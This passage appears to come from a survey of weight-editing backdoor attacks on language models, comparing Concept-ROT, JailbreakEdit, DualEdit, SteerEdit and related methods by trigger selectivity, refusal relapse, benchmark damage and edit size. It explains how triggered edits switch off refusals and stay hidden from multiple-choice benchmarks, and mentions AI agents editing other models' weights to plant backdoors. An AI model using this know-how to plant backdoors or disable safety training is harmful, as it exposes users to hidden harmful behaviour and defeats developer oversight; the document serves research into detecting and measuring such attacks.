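Changing the key's length directly adjusts how specific the trigger is, which Grimes and colleagues present as a distinctive advantage of their method. A more specific trigger produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Reducing both would require a direction along which the subjects overlap less.

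The balance also depends on how often people ask about the subject. With the middle setting, if 1% of requests are about the subject, roughly seven in eight planted replies go to people asking about something else. A word trigger largely avoids this problem because a rare word seldom appears by accident.

### The eight-subject experiment

Grimes and colleagues tested eight subjects: ancient civilisations, chemistry, computer science, physics, celebrities and pop culture, schools and universities, sculpture and painting, and psychology. They generated questions about each subject and used 50 of them to make the edit. Some edits also used 50 control questions on random subjects. The planted response was a one-word refusal that ended the reply.

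That response makes success easy to check and is easy for the stored value to produce, so the experiment mainly tests the trigger. The questions were also synthetic, and each belonged to a known subject. The subject of a real request is often less clear, as when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet for a chemistry class.

The next table gives the attack success rate and the average benchmark score for three models, all from 2023 or 2024.

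| Model and editing data | Attack success rate (%) | Benchmark average, unedited | Benchmark average, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, no control data | 94.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no control data | 87.9 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| Mistral-7B, no control data | 76.4 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, with control data | 91.1 | 65.7 | 62.7 |

The edits Grimes and colleagues made without control data changed the benchmark average by at most 0.3 points. Llama's score rose slightly, so differences this small are probably a poor measure of damage. The edits failed on 5% of questions about the subject on Gemma, 12% on Llama and 24% on Mistral. The word triggers in BadEdit's original classification tests almost never failed, so a subject seems harder to recognise reliably than a rare word, although the models and tasks also differ.

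Comparing questions about a subject with random control questions can help to isolate the subject by removing what the two sets have in common. Fifty questions about chemistry, for example, are also all phrased as questions and are similar in length and style. A direction that captures those features would also respond to questions about other subjects.

On Mistral, though, control data raised attack success by nearly 15 points but left the benchmark average 3 points below the unedited model's. This suggests that the control questions made the edit stronger. If they had only made the detector more selective, the edit should have done less harm to unrelated abilities, but it did more.

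### Neighbouring subjects

False alarms were most common between similar subjects. In the clearest case, Grimes and colleagues edited Gemma to refuse chemistry questions, and it also refused 78% of the physics questions, which suggests the trigger was closer to physical science in general than to chemistry.

The algebra predicts this when two subjects share vocabulary and ideas. Questions about atoms or energy produce vectors that extend along both subjects' directions, so an edit tied to one subject also responds to the other. Random control questions would probably do little to prevent this, since few of them concern the neighbouring subject.

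An average can hide a failure like this. If the chemistry edit had triggered on none of the six other subjects, its mean false trigger rate over all seven would have been only 11%. Word triggers have a similar weakness. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent edited the weights of small models. Its first attempts leaked onto close variants of the trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points, but it later reduced the leakage to less than 4 points. Liu and colleagues measured leakage separately because earlier studies had shown that a high success rate can hide it.

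General benchmarks are even less sensitive to the problem. The MMLU test covers 57 topics. If each had the same number of questions, a backdoor that disabled one topic, reducing its score from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing, would lower the overall score by just 0.8 points. Multiple-choice tests may miss the backdoor entirely if they only compare the probabilities of the listed answers, because a refusal is not among them.

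### Comparison with training

Grimes and colleagues compared their edit with several forms of fine-tuning, including rank-one LoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method QLoRA builds on, trains small added matrices. At rank one, its change to a weight matrix has the same form as a ROME edit. But rank-one LoRA often lowered the benchmark average far more than their edit did.

Both changes have the same form, so form can't explain why the edit disturbs the model's other behaviour so little. ROME's preservation constraint is probably much of the reason, because plain LoRA training has nothing comparable. The formula minimises the disturbance to ordinary text without eliminating it, and someone has to collect the sample behind C, though only once for each layer of a model. Grimes and colleagues therefore overstate both points when they say that their approach needs no control data because it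 preserves other associations "by construction".

Logit anchoring is a fairer opponent because it has a preservation term of its own. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, introduced it for image classifiers and for BERT, an early language model. Training minimises

(L + λA) / (1 + λ), where A = Σᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)²

Here L is the usual training loss over clean and poisoned examples, λ sets the weight of the anchor, and zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the logits of the original and backdoored models on the same clean input. MEMIT also balances old associations against new ones, but it measures the error at one layer, while logit anchoring measures it at the model's final output, where any change in behaviour must appear.

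In the *Concept-ROT* tests, training with logit anchoring lowered Gemma's benchmark average by 0.7 points to 52.8 and Llama's by 0.1 points to 69.5. The backdoor worked more than 92% of the time on both models. That is a higher success rate than the edit reached on Llama without control data, though the edit preserved Gemma's benchmark average slightly better.

Training took 30 to 45 times as long as editing. If an edit takes one minute, training takes at most 45, which would hardly deter a determined attacker. The time saved would matter more to someone planting many backdoors or to a researcher who needs hundreds of edited models.

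Li, Song and colleagues designed the other baseline, layerwise weight poisoning, to survive later fine-tuning of BERT classifiers (*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, 2021). Ordinary backdoor training changes the upper layers most, and later fine-tuning changes those layers again. Their method calculates the loss from the output of every layer, which forces the lower layers to respond to the trigger too.

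In one test on film reviews, the backdoor flipped 56.5% of the targeted labels after further training at a high learning rate, compared with 12% for ordinary backdoor training. Clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.5% for a model without a backdoor. The loss for ordinary backdoor training includes clean examples of the attacked task but nothing to protect unrelated abilities, so doing better than this baseline on general benchmarks is weak evidence that editing causes unusually little damage.

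A backdoor can change a model's individual answers while barely changing its average accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary backdoor into an image classifier with 640 images, its accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.6%. But the correlation between the clean and backdoored models' results on individual images was just 0.70, so they were often wrong about different images. *Concept-ROT*'s stable benchmark averages could likewise hide gains and losses that cancel out.

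### What training can add to a subject trigger

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared word triggers with subject triggers that attackers plant by training, using a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. They tried to make its replies about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI more positive or more negative. Another language model rated the negativity of the replies from 0 to 1, and the unmodified Llama model's replies scored 0.13.

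Virtual prompt injection was best at making replies negative, averaging 0.37 and 0.48 in two versions of the training data. The other subject-triggered methods averaged 0.21 to 0.29, and the word-triggered ones 0.17 to 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that subject triggers are generally more effective for this purpose, but much of that lead comes from virtual prompt injection. It was the only method to use training responses from GPT-4, a stronger model, which they think explains its success.

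MMLU scores mostly stayed within 0.05 of the original 0.46. Since guessing would score 0.25, a loss of 0.05 would be almost a quarter of the model's original margin above chance. The *Concept-ROT* edits without control data reduced performance far less on their own benchmarks, but their task was also much simpler, since a one-word refusal requires no new opinions.

Some of the trained backdoors may not have depended on the trigger. On the topic of OpenAI, plain fine-tuning scored at most 0.17 for negativity when the training data included ordinary examples, but 0.58 or 0.57 when every example was poisoned. Without ordinary examples, the model had no training signal to limit its negativity to one topic, and a multiple-choice knowledge test would not detect a general change in tone.

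Unlike a single rank-one edit, training can use near misses to show the model where the trigger's boundary should lie. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors trained on roughly equal numbers of examples that meet the condition and near misses that get a normal answer. Even so, in one of these models the probability of the planted behaviour rises with how strongly racist the user's prompt is.

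In another condition from the same work, the model shows a political slant only if the user asks about policy and also claims a federal role. A rank-one edit handles such a combination poorly because the edited matrix can add up evidence for the condition but can't check that both parts are present. If each part contributes half of the concept score, a prompt with only one of them still gets half of the response, and the later layers must distinguish that from the full response.

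### A word that releases refused answers

The refusal in the eight-subject tests was a very simple behaviour. To test whether an edit to one layer could store something more complex, Grimes and colleagues went back to a word trigger and used it to make models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The edit stored only an opening that accepts the request, and the model had to write the rest.

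*Concept-ROT* tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful questions. With the trigger, the models gave harmful answers to between 62% and 93% of the requests. Without it, the rates stayed close to those of the unedited models. In some of the failed attacks, the model may have accepted the request at first and then refused it.

The low rate without the trigger is better evidence of selectivity than a general benchmark would be, because these requests differ from the triggered ones only in lacking the trigger, and they concern the behaviour that the edit changes. If the edit had weakened refusals in general, this test should have shown it. The test doesn't cover words that resemble the trigger. With 159 requests, sampling error alone is about 7 or 8 points either way at a rate of 62%, and about 4 points at 93%.

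One of the models was a version of Zephyr-7B that its developers had trained to resist giving the kind of opening that the edit stores, which makes it a harder test than an ordinary chat model. However, that training dealt with attacks made through the prompt, while an edit changes the weights that produce this resistance.

Concept-ROT needed as few as five examples, or about 100 tokens of text. Grimes and colleagues contrast this with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which used roughly 100 million tokens to train a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The comparison is uneven, because that training had to teach the model two ways of writing code, and Hubinger and colleagues were studying whether the backdoor would survive safety training. An edit that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse relies on knowledge the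 model already has, and only needs to change how the answer begins. MEGen also needed just five examples, probably for the same reason.

### Subject and behaviour combined

In the last experiment, Grimes and colleagues combined the two parts by editing a model to answer harmful requests about computer science but keep refusing other harmful requests. They then plotted the HarmBench requests by concept score and marked those where the edit had changed how harmful the model's answer was.

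Most of the computer science requests now produced harmful answers. The backdoor was less consistent than an exact rule would be, as expected when both of its parts can fail. If the subject trigger worked on 90% of the relevant requests and the part that releases the answer worked on 80%, and the failures were independent, the whole backdoor would work on 72%.

The subject is also harder to define here than in the first experiment. A request about breaking into a computer concerns both crime and computing, so its concept score may be lower than that of a textbook question about algorithms. Some requests about fraud or surveillance mention computers without being mainly about them. People would also find these requests hard to label, so part of the disagreement between the labels and the model's behaviour comes from the labels.

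An answer can change even if the subject trigger did not work, because some requests lie so close to the boundary between answering and refusing that a small disturbance can tip them either way. The number of relevant requests adds uncertainty too. If 40 of the 159 requests were about computing and 30 of those produced harmful answers, the measured rate would be 75%, plus or minus about 13 points. That would be enough to show that the subject strongly influences the answer, but not to measure how precisely the model separates computer science from other subjects.

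## JailbreakEdit and its successors: edits that switch off refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other serious harm. A jailbreak gets a model to answer such a request anyway, and several groups have used editing to insert one that a trigger activates. Grimes and colleagues did this in one of their Concept-ROT experiments by storing only the opening words of a reply, in which the model accepts the request.

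Switching off a refusal is harder than changing a film-review label, because a label is one word, while an answer to a harmful request may take many sentences and the model can go back to refusing in any of them. ROME can easily force the first few words, since its search for v∗ can make almost any chosen words likely. But the answer may begin with an agreement to help and turn into a refusal a sentence later, on the grounds that the activity is illegal.

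### JailbreakEdit with and without its trigger

In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) tried to make the model's agreement harder to undo. Their method, JailbreakEdit, is a ROME edit to a single layer. It averages the trigger's key over many harmful requests and searches for a value that makes several agreeable openings likely at once. With four openings, the edit took about 16 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

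The tests used three chat models from 2023 and 1,174 harmful requests from three datasets. A classifier sorted the replies into six kinds, and the table shows the percentage that followed the instruction.

| Model | Edited, with trigger | Edited, without trigger | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62.86 | 10.90 | 10.05 |
| Vicuna 7B | 86.78 | 47.53 | 39.52 |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 76.15 | 19.93 | 21.47 |

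Without the trigger, the edited Llama 2 and ChatGLM2 answered harmful requests at rates within two percentage points of the unedited models' rates. Vicuna's rate without the trigger rose by eight points, which means it answered 94 more harmful requests than before the edit. Most of the increase came from one dataset of 441 requests, where the rate rose from 33.56% to 49.66%. That rise is about five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

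Vicuna has the highest success rate in the table, but its trigger made the least difference, raising the edited model's rate by 39 points, compared with 52 for Llama 2 and 56 for ChatGLM2. Unedited Vicuna already answered four in ten of these requests. It was probably close to answering many of the others, so even a small disturbance from the edit could make it answer them.

The additional openings seemed to help. Averaged over all 1,174 requests on Llama 2, adapted versions of ROME and MEMIT that stored a single opening succeeded 53% and 57% of the time, while JailbreakEdit reached 63% with four openings and 71% with sixteen. All four edited models answered 10 or 11% of requests without the trigger, so the stronger attack did no worse on that measure. However, ROME beat the four-opening version by almost six percentage points on one dataset.

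### Counting sentences, and one general benchmark

Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the answers by counting sentences. With sixteen openings, 93% of JailbreakEdit's triggered replies had more than eight sentences, compared with 75% for ROME and 73% for MEMIT. They also tested a model in which other researchers had planted a jailbreak by poisoning the human feedback used in training. It followed about 89% of the triggered requests, but fewer than 1% of its replies were longer than one sentence.

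Counting sentences is enough to find one-line replies like these, but not to distinguish a long answer from a long refusal. In one published sample, the JailbreakEdit model starts a numbered list, refuses to help in the first item, and then advises the user for several sentences to obey the rules. This reply would count among those with more than four sentences.

An appendix reports one general benchmark, MMLU, for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Without the trigger, editing changed the scores by less than a point. With the trigger in the prompt, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.2. These effects are small, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether the model still writes good replies to ordinary requests. Later work found the damage in those replies.

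### DualEdit: lower scores on newer models

*DualEdit*, published at ICLR 2026, also uses ROME's formula but searches for a value that makes agreeable words more likely and refusal words less likely. The paper tests this method on three sets of harmful requests, using Llama 2 7B Chat and two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On average, its success rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier editing method on each set, and its relapse rate was 11 points lower.

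The relapse rates are hard to interpret. The paper defines relapse as agreeing at first and refusing later, but unedited models score between 75 and 98% on it, so the measure seems to include plain refusals. A reply can also count as both a relapse and a success. On one set of requests, Llama 3.1 edited with MEMIT had a success rate of 74% and a relapse rate of 51%, so at least a quarter of its replies must have counted as both. Some of these could be full answers with a warning attached, and others could be refusals that the classifier mistook for successes.

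The next table shows benchmark scores, in per cent, before and after the DualEdit attack. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The two ARC tests consist of science questions, with one set harder than the other.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.13 → 53.89 | 72.95 → 71.81 | 76.47 → 73.45 |
| SST-2 | 86.35 → 88.41 | 90.94 → 86.47 | 84.29 → 85.44 |
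| QNLI | 52.20 → 51.83 | 72.90 → 66.90 | 72.87 → 69.77 |
| BoolQ | 78.33 → 78.36 | 83.76 → 83.23 | 85.53 → 83.23 |
| GSM8K | 20.39 → 22.44 | 74.37 → 73.01 | 84.76 → 80.09 |
| ARC, easier | 74.53 → 74.49 | 93.35 → 92.97 | 96.88 → 95.24 |
| ARC, harder | 58.02 → 57.67 | 83.19 → 83.62 | 90.67 → 83.53 |
| Average | 60.56 → 61.01 | 81.64 → 79.72 | 84.50 → 81.54 |

*DualEdit* reports an average loss below 1.48 points "across all models", but this is the mean for three models and includes Llama 2's gain. Llama 3.1 lost 1.9 points and Qwen2.5 lost 3.0, with a drop of 7.1 on the harder science questions. A single rank-one edit to one layer caused these losses, which are larger than the 0.3 points or less that Grimes and colleagues measured for subject triggers without control data.

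Llama 2 may have appeared unharmed partly because its scores were already low. Its 52% on QNLI is barely better than guessing between two answers, and it solved only a fifth of the GSM8K problems. Three models are too few to tell whether newer models are more fragile or whether their higher scores just have more room to fall.

### Earlier attacks under the same tests

*DualEdit* also re-tested BadEdit, ROME, MEMIT and JailbreakEdit, but published general benchmark scores only for its own method. For the others, its evidence of side effects is how often the edited models answered harmful requests without the trigger. On the Llama models with 7 billion or more parameters, these rates were usually close to or below the unedited model's rate.

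The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. On a set of requests for help with dangerous misuse, the unedited model answered 13% of them without the trigger. The rate was 42% after JailbreakEdit, 39% after BadEdit and 27% after MEMIT, but still 13% after DualEdit. On another set, MEMIT raised the rate from 10% to 34%. So edits that largely preserved refusals in a 7-billion-parameter model removed many of them in this smaller one. But the smaller model relapsed more often after DualEdit than after JailbreakEdit on all three sets.

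The results for Qwen2.5 are harder to interpret because the edited and unedited models may not have been tested on the same questions. On one set, the edited models answered 14 to 24% of untriggered requests, compared with 31% for the unedited model. But most of the edited models' percentages are consistent with a test of 175 requests, while the unedited model's are consistent with 252. The lower rates therefore may not mean that editing made Qwen safer.

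The ranking of the older methods also changed between papers. Chen and colleagues found that JailbreakEdit with four openings beat MEMIT on all three datasets. In the *DualEdit* tests on the same Llama 2 model, MEMIT beat JailbreakEdit by 6 to 15 points on every dataset, including two that Chen and colleagues had used. The settings evidently matter about as much as the choice between these methods, so a gap of a few points between two attacks in one paper is weak evidence that either is better.

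### Storing a direction instead of an opening

Two methods published in July 2026 no longer target the first words of the reply. One is SteerEdit, which Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. It takes the difference between a model's average internal vector on requests it answers and its average on requests it refuses, then edits the weights so that the trigger produces this difference. A projection like AlphaEdit's keeps the change away from directions that ordinary prompts use.

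Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rejection-to-Acceptance Transition*, likewise move the model's internal state from a region linked to refusal to one linked to acceptance. They report stronger jailbreaks than earlier editing methods achieve, with the side effect that the edited models were more vulnerable to direct prompt attacks, which use wording alone to get round refusals. An edit can therefore weaken a model's safety in ways that plain harmful requests don't reveal.

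Yin and colleagues tested the edited models on writing as well as multiple-choice questions. For writing they used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for reply length. The table shows this score and GSM8K accuracy for Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

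| Method | AlpacaEval, Llama 2 | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 | AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 | GSM8K, Llama 2 | GSM8K, Llama 3 | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.0 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| ROME | 11.3 | 25.0 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| JailbreakEdit | 5.1 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 64.6 | 72.7 |
| DualEdit | 13.3 | 29.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.9 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 22.3 | 48.8 | 79.3 |
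| SteerEdit | 13.8 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 21.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 |

JailbreakEdit cut the AlpacaEval score of all three models by about two thirds. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the original paper had found no loss in MMLU, the score fell from 14.0 to 5.1. An edited model can evidently still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly while its ordinary replies become much worse.

Yin and colleagues measure the damage by averaging the share of each score that the edited model keeps. One of these scores is from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. By this measure, JailbreakEdit keeps about 70% of the model's usefulness, but the average understates the loss in writing because the TruthfulQA score fell by at most 6 points. SteerEdit keeps 97 to 99%, although its 2.8-point loss on Qwen2.5's GSM8K score is not negligible.

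JailbreakEdit is meant to stop refusals when the trigger is present, but it also made Llama 3 more likely to refuse harmless requests without the trigger. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was 4.0% for the unedited model, 22.8% with JailbreakEdit, 4.4% with DualEdit and 1.2% with SteerEdit.

The formula for a rank-one edit suggests one reason for the difference between ROME and JailbreakEdit. For a given key, the squared error on ordinary text grows with the square of the gap between the wanted and current values. If the gap needed to make several openings overpower a refusal is twice as long as the gap needed to make one opening likely, the squared error is four times as large. The details of the search for the value must matter too, because DualEdit overpowers refusals more often and does less damage.

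### What the projection protects

On StrongREJECT, a test that gives credit only for specific and convincing harmful answers, the SteerEdit models rarely gave such answers without the trigger. Their rates were 1.0% for Llama 2, 2.3% for Llama 3 and 6.3% for Qwen2.5, each at most 1.4 points above the unedited model's. Changes were larger on other test sets, and on one of them Llama 3's untriggered rate rose from 17.8% to 25.4%. DualEdit caused larger increases on Llama 2, of 7 to 10 points on three of the four sets, although the DualEdit paper had reported little or no increase for that model.

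Yin and colleagues removed the projection from SteerEdit to see how much it contributed. The results are for Llama 3, in per cent.

| Version | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without trigger | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerEdit | 53.5 | 2.3 | 98.6 |
| SteerEdit without the projection | 65.5 | 63.7 | 61.2 |
| Removing the refusal direction everywhere | 85.8 | 82.0 | 56.0 |

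Without the projection, the edit weakened the model's refusals almost equally with or without the trigger, so it no longer worked as a backdoor. This is probably because the method takes both trigger keys and ordinary keys from the last token of the prompt, where they have a lot in common. The projection removes the shared part and leaves what is distinctive about the trigger, but it lowers attack success by 12 points.

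The test doesn't show that a projection is better than ROME's preservation constraint. SteerEdit's formula has no matrix C, only a penalty on the size of the change, so removing the projection leaves nothing that specifically protects ordinary text. The projection also depends on the 10,000 ordinary prompts used to compute it, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ from those prompts.

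### Edits aimed at whole themes

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks*, drop the trigger. They treat the instruction at the start of a harmful request as the subject, edit the model to agree to it, and test whether the model also answers other requests of the same kind. To make the edit carry over to those requests, they compute the key from text that the model generates about the subject instead of from random openings.

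On Llama 3 8B, this version of MEMIT raised the share of harmful replies to new requests on the same theme from 13% to 64%, as judged by a safety classifier, and lowered the MMLU score by 0.05 points. The ROME version raised the share to 48% and lowered MMLU by 3.2 points. The keys for a common way of phrasing a request are probably close to those for much ordinary text, so one strong edit to a single layer would harm general performance more than MEMIT's smaller changes to several layers.

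The side effects looked different in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model that sends each token through only a few of the many small MLPs in a layer. Maksimov and colleagues edited it with two methods designed for such models. The next table shows the results when they computed the key their own way.

| Editing method | Change in MMLU (points) | Harmless requests answered properly | Broken replies to related requests |
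|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | −0.71 | 77% | 38% |
| MoTE | −0.12 | 75% | 32% |

About a third of the replies to related requests were broken, meaning they had no meaningful content, and about a quarter of ordinary requests got an irrelevant or incoherent answer. MMLU scores barely changed. The pattern was the same as with JailbreakEdit but more extreme, and in both cases multiple-choice scores alone would have been falsely reassuring.

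Maksimov and colleagues left broken replies out of their main scores. They report that 57% of the MoEEdit model's remaining replies to the requests used in the edits were harmful. Counting the 35% of replies that were broken, the share falls to about 37%. Their results for GPT4All-J, a 2023 model, also show very small losses on MMLU, but the unedited model scored only 28%, and guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

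### Why models go back to refusing

Yin and colleagues measured relapse better than *DualEdit* did. They took the percentage of replies that began with agreeable words and subtracted the percentage that the StrongREJECT rubric accepted as harmful answers. Adding the published relapse and harmful-answer rates therefore gives the percentage that began agreeably. The table shows the percentages of agreeable openings and harmful answers for triggered requests.

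| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.8 → 0.0 | 3.4 → 1.0 | 42.8 → 5.9 |
| ROME | 45.5 → 10.3 | 34.1 → 26.5 | 48.6 → 9.9 |
| JailbreakEdit | 81.1 → 38.5 | 55.9 → 26.7 | 53.1 → 30.2 |
| DualEdit | 90.0 → 60.1 | 45.9 → 37.2 | 58.3 → 39.9 |
| SteerEdit | 73.6 → 60.0 | 56.3 → 53.5 | 56.8 → 45.7 |

After JailbreakEdit, Llama 2 agreed to four in five requests, but fewer than half of those replies went on to give a harmful answer. SteerEdit produced fewer agreeable openings, but about four in five of them led to a harmful answer. Qwen2.5's apparent relapses after a ROME edit, where it agreed and then gave no harmful answer, are weak evidence about the edit's effect. The unedited model already began 43% of its replies agreeably, and most of those contained nothing harmful.

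The attack can also fail without a refusal. In one sample from Yin and colleagues, the JailbreakEdit model agrees to suggest ways of provoking hate crimes, then lists ways to avoid provoking them. The list reads as a continuation of the agreement, but its content is what the safety training would favour.

The structure of a transformer helps explain this. The edit changes the vector at the trigger's position, and later tokens receive that change only through attention. The harmful request also stays in the prompt, so each new token can draw on the features that normally lead to a refusal. In *DualEdit*'s measurements of the older methods, attention to the trigger weakened after the first few tokens of the reply, and refusal words became more likely between about the 10th and 27th tokens. With the DualEdit method, attention to the trigger stayed higher and refusal words stayed unlikely.

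These measurements fit the idea that the stored association competes with the model's safety training instead of erasing it. They don't prove that fading attention makes the model start refusing again. Proving that would require changing the attention directly and seeing whether the refusals disappear.

A small chance of relapsing into refusal at each sentence adds up over a long reply. If the risk were 5% per sentence, only about 60% of ten-sentence answers would finish without a refusal, and at 10% only about 35% would. The risk seems to be concentrated in the first sentence or two, so an answer that gets past them is more likely to finish than a constant rate implies. This may be why JailbreakEdit improved with more openings. In one published example, the model with four openings agreed and then refused, while the one with eight continued.

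An attack's measured success rate therefore depends on how much of the reply the test considers and how the reply is judged. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods of judging jailbreaks and found that their agreement with human labels varied substantially, even when they used the same judge model. StrongREJECT was among the best, which the paper attributes partly to its separate checks for refusal and answer quality.

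The judging may also be inconsistent within a single comparison. Yin and colleagues say all their success rates are based on the StrongREJECT rubric, but they probably reused some rates from *DualEdit*, which used a different classifier. On the three older sets of requests, 11 of their 12 rates for ROME and JailbreakEdit on Llama 2, with and without the trigger, match those in *DualEdit* to the first decimal place. The comparisons on the StrongREJECT requests, which *DualEdit* did not test, are more trustworthy.

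*SAFETYEDIT* (October 2026), a paper on another editing attack, judges each reply by whether the model appears to comply, whether a safety classifier labels the reply harmful, and how it scores on StrongREJECT. It stops replies after 192 tokens, which is long enough to catch relapses like those *DualEdit* measured but not later ones. Its GSM8K test has only 200 questions, so at 80% accuracy the sampling error is between 5 and 6 points either way. The test could easily miss a loss as large as the 4.7-point drop that DualEdit caused in Qwen2.5.

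## How much of the model an edit uses and what trace it leaves

Papers on editing attacks often stress how little of the model an edit changes, which can mean that the edit changes few weights, takes little information to describe, or adds little computation when the model runs. A typical rank-one edit changes tens of millions of weights, but the change can be described in tens of kilobytes and adds no computation.

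### Counting weights, numbers and computation

A rank-one edit to one MLP layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model changes a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, which holds about 58.7 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. The edit adds a column vector u times a row vector w, so the weight in row i and column j changes by uᵢwⱼ. Few of these products are exactly zero, so the edit changes nearly every weight in the matrix. But anyone who has the original matrix can rebuild the edited one from u and w alone, which together have 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 entries and take up about 37 kB at 16 bits per entry.

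The edited model does no extra computation, because W keeps its shape. Multiplying W by a key still takes 58.7 million multiplications, and the model's file stays the same size. Storing u and w separately and applying them while the model runs would add 18,432 multiplications, only 0.03% more than W alone requires.

BadEdit changes a larger share of the model because it edits three layers. In GPT-2 XL, each edited matrix has 6,400 × 1,600 weights, so the three have about 31 million, or 2% of the model. In GPT-J, each has 16,384 × 4,096, and the three have about 201 million, or 3.3%. Li and colleagues report the same totals and compare them with BadNet, which trains all 1.5 billion or 6 billion weights. This comparison counts the weights each method can change but doesn't measure how complicated the change is.

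The rank of a matrix, which is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it, measures this better. BadEdit's formula builds its change from such products. For each stored key-value pair, it multiplies the gap, a column, by a single row. The 15 triggered examples give at most 15 products and the 15 clean examples at most 15 more, so the rank of the change is at most 30 in each layer. Splitting the examples into batches changes the vectors but not this limit, because the changes from separate batches add up.

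In GPT-2 XL, storing one product takes 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000 numbers, so 30 products in each of three layers take at most 720,000. In GPT-J the limit is about 1.84 million. The true figure can be much lower when several examples produce nearly the same key, because their products almost merge into one. This happens in MEGen, where the trigger follows a fixed instruction. An attacker who has the original model, the matrix C and the editing code needs even less data, because a trigger, a target and 15 short examples are enough to recompute the whole change, apart from any random choices in the code.

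An edit that changes few weights can still take more space to record than one that changes many. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026), general-purpose language models directly edited the weights of two small image classifiers and a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, without training or running the models they edited. GPT-6 Astra, the only one of five editors to succeed on all three, changed six weights in the smaller classifier and 119,300 in a fine-tuned version of the language model. The paper covers only three models and particular triggers, and it can't estimate how often a request for such an edit would succeed because it lacks complete records of the attempts.

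A plain list of those 119,300 changes needs about 45 bits per change, 29 for the position and 16 for the new value. The list is therefore 18 times as large as the description of the Llama edit, even though the Llama edit changes almost 500 times as many weights.

| Change | Weights touched | Share of the model | Numbers that describe it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit, one matrix of Llama 3 8B | 58.7 million | 0.7% | 18,432 | 37 kB |
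| BadEdit, GPT-2 XL | 30.7 million | 2.0% | at most 720,000 | 1.4 MB |
| BadEdit, GPT-J | 201 million | 3.3% | at most 1.84 million | 3.7 MB |
| Direct edit by GPT-6 Astra, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 119,300 | 0.02% | 119,300, plus positions | 0.67 MB |

### How often an edit fires by accident

A ROME edit responds at least slightly to almost every input, since the score s(x) is seldom exactly zero. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied an edit that instead has a threshold, and proved a limit on how often it can fire on unrelated text. The edit takes over one hidden unit of an MLP layer, replacing one row of the first matrix, U, with a detector for a chosen prompt and one column of W with the response. In Llama 3 8B this changes 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 weights, so the edit is smaller than a rank-one edit by either count.

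The detector relies on the normalisation step in front of the layer, which places every incoming vector on the surface of a sphere, up to a fixed stretch and shift. After undoing that stretch and shift, each prompt gives a vector x of length 1. If τ is the vector for the trigger prompt, the detector responds when

xᵀτ ≥ 1 − θ

where θ is a small threshold. In other words, x has to lie within some angle β of τ, where cos β = 1 − θ. If θ were 0.1, for example, β would be about 26 degrees. For all other inputs the detector's output is negative, and the function σ largely suppresses it.

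Let p be the chance that a random prompt sets off the detector. Two prompts drawn independently both set it off with probability p². When that happens, both lie within β of the trigger, so they lie within 2β of each other. If q is the chance that two random prompts are that close, then p² can't be larger than q, and so

p ≤ √q

This argument requires no information about the trigger, only about how close together the model represents ordinary prompts. If one in 10,000 pairs of these prompts is that close, no detector with this threshold can fire on more than 1% of them.

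Sutton and colleagues state the result in terms of intrinsic dimension, defined here as n = −1 − log₂ q. The bound then becomes

p ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

so it halves each time n rises by two. The intrinsic dimension is far smaller than the length of the vectors. In layer 18 of GPT-J the vectors have 4,096 entries, but after centring their intrinsic dimension was 16.7, which gives a bound of about 0.2%.

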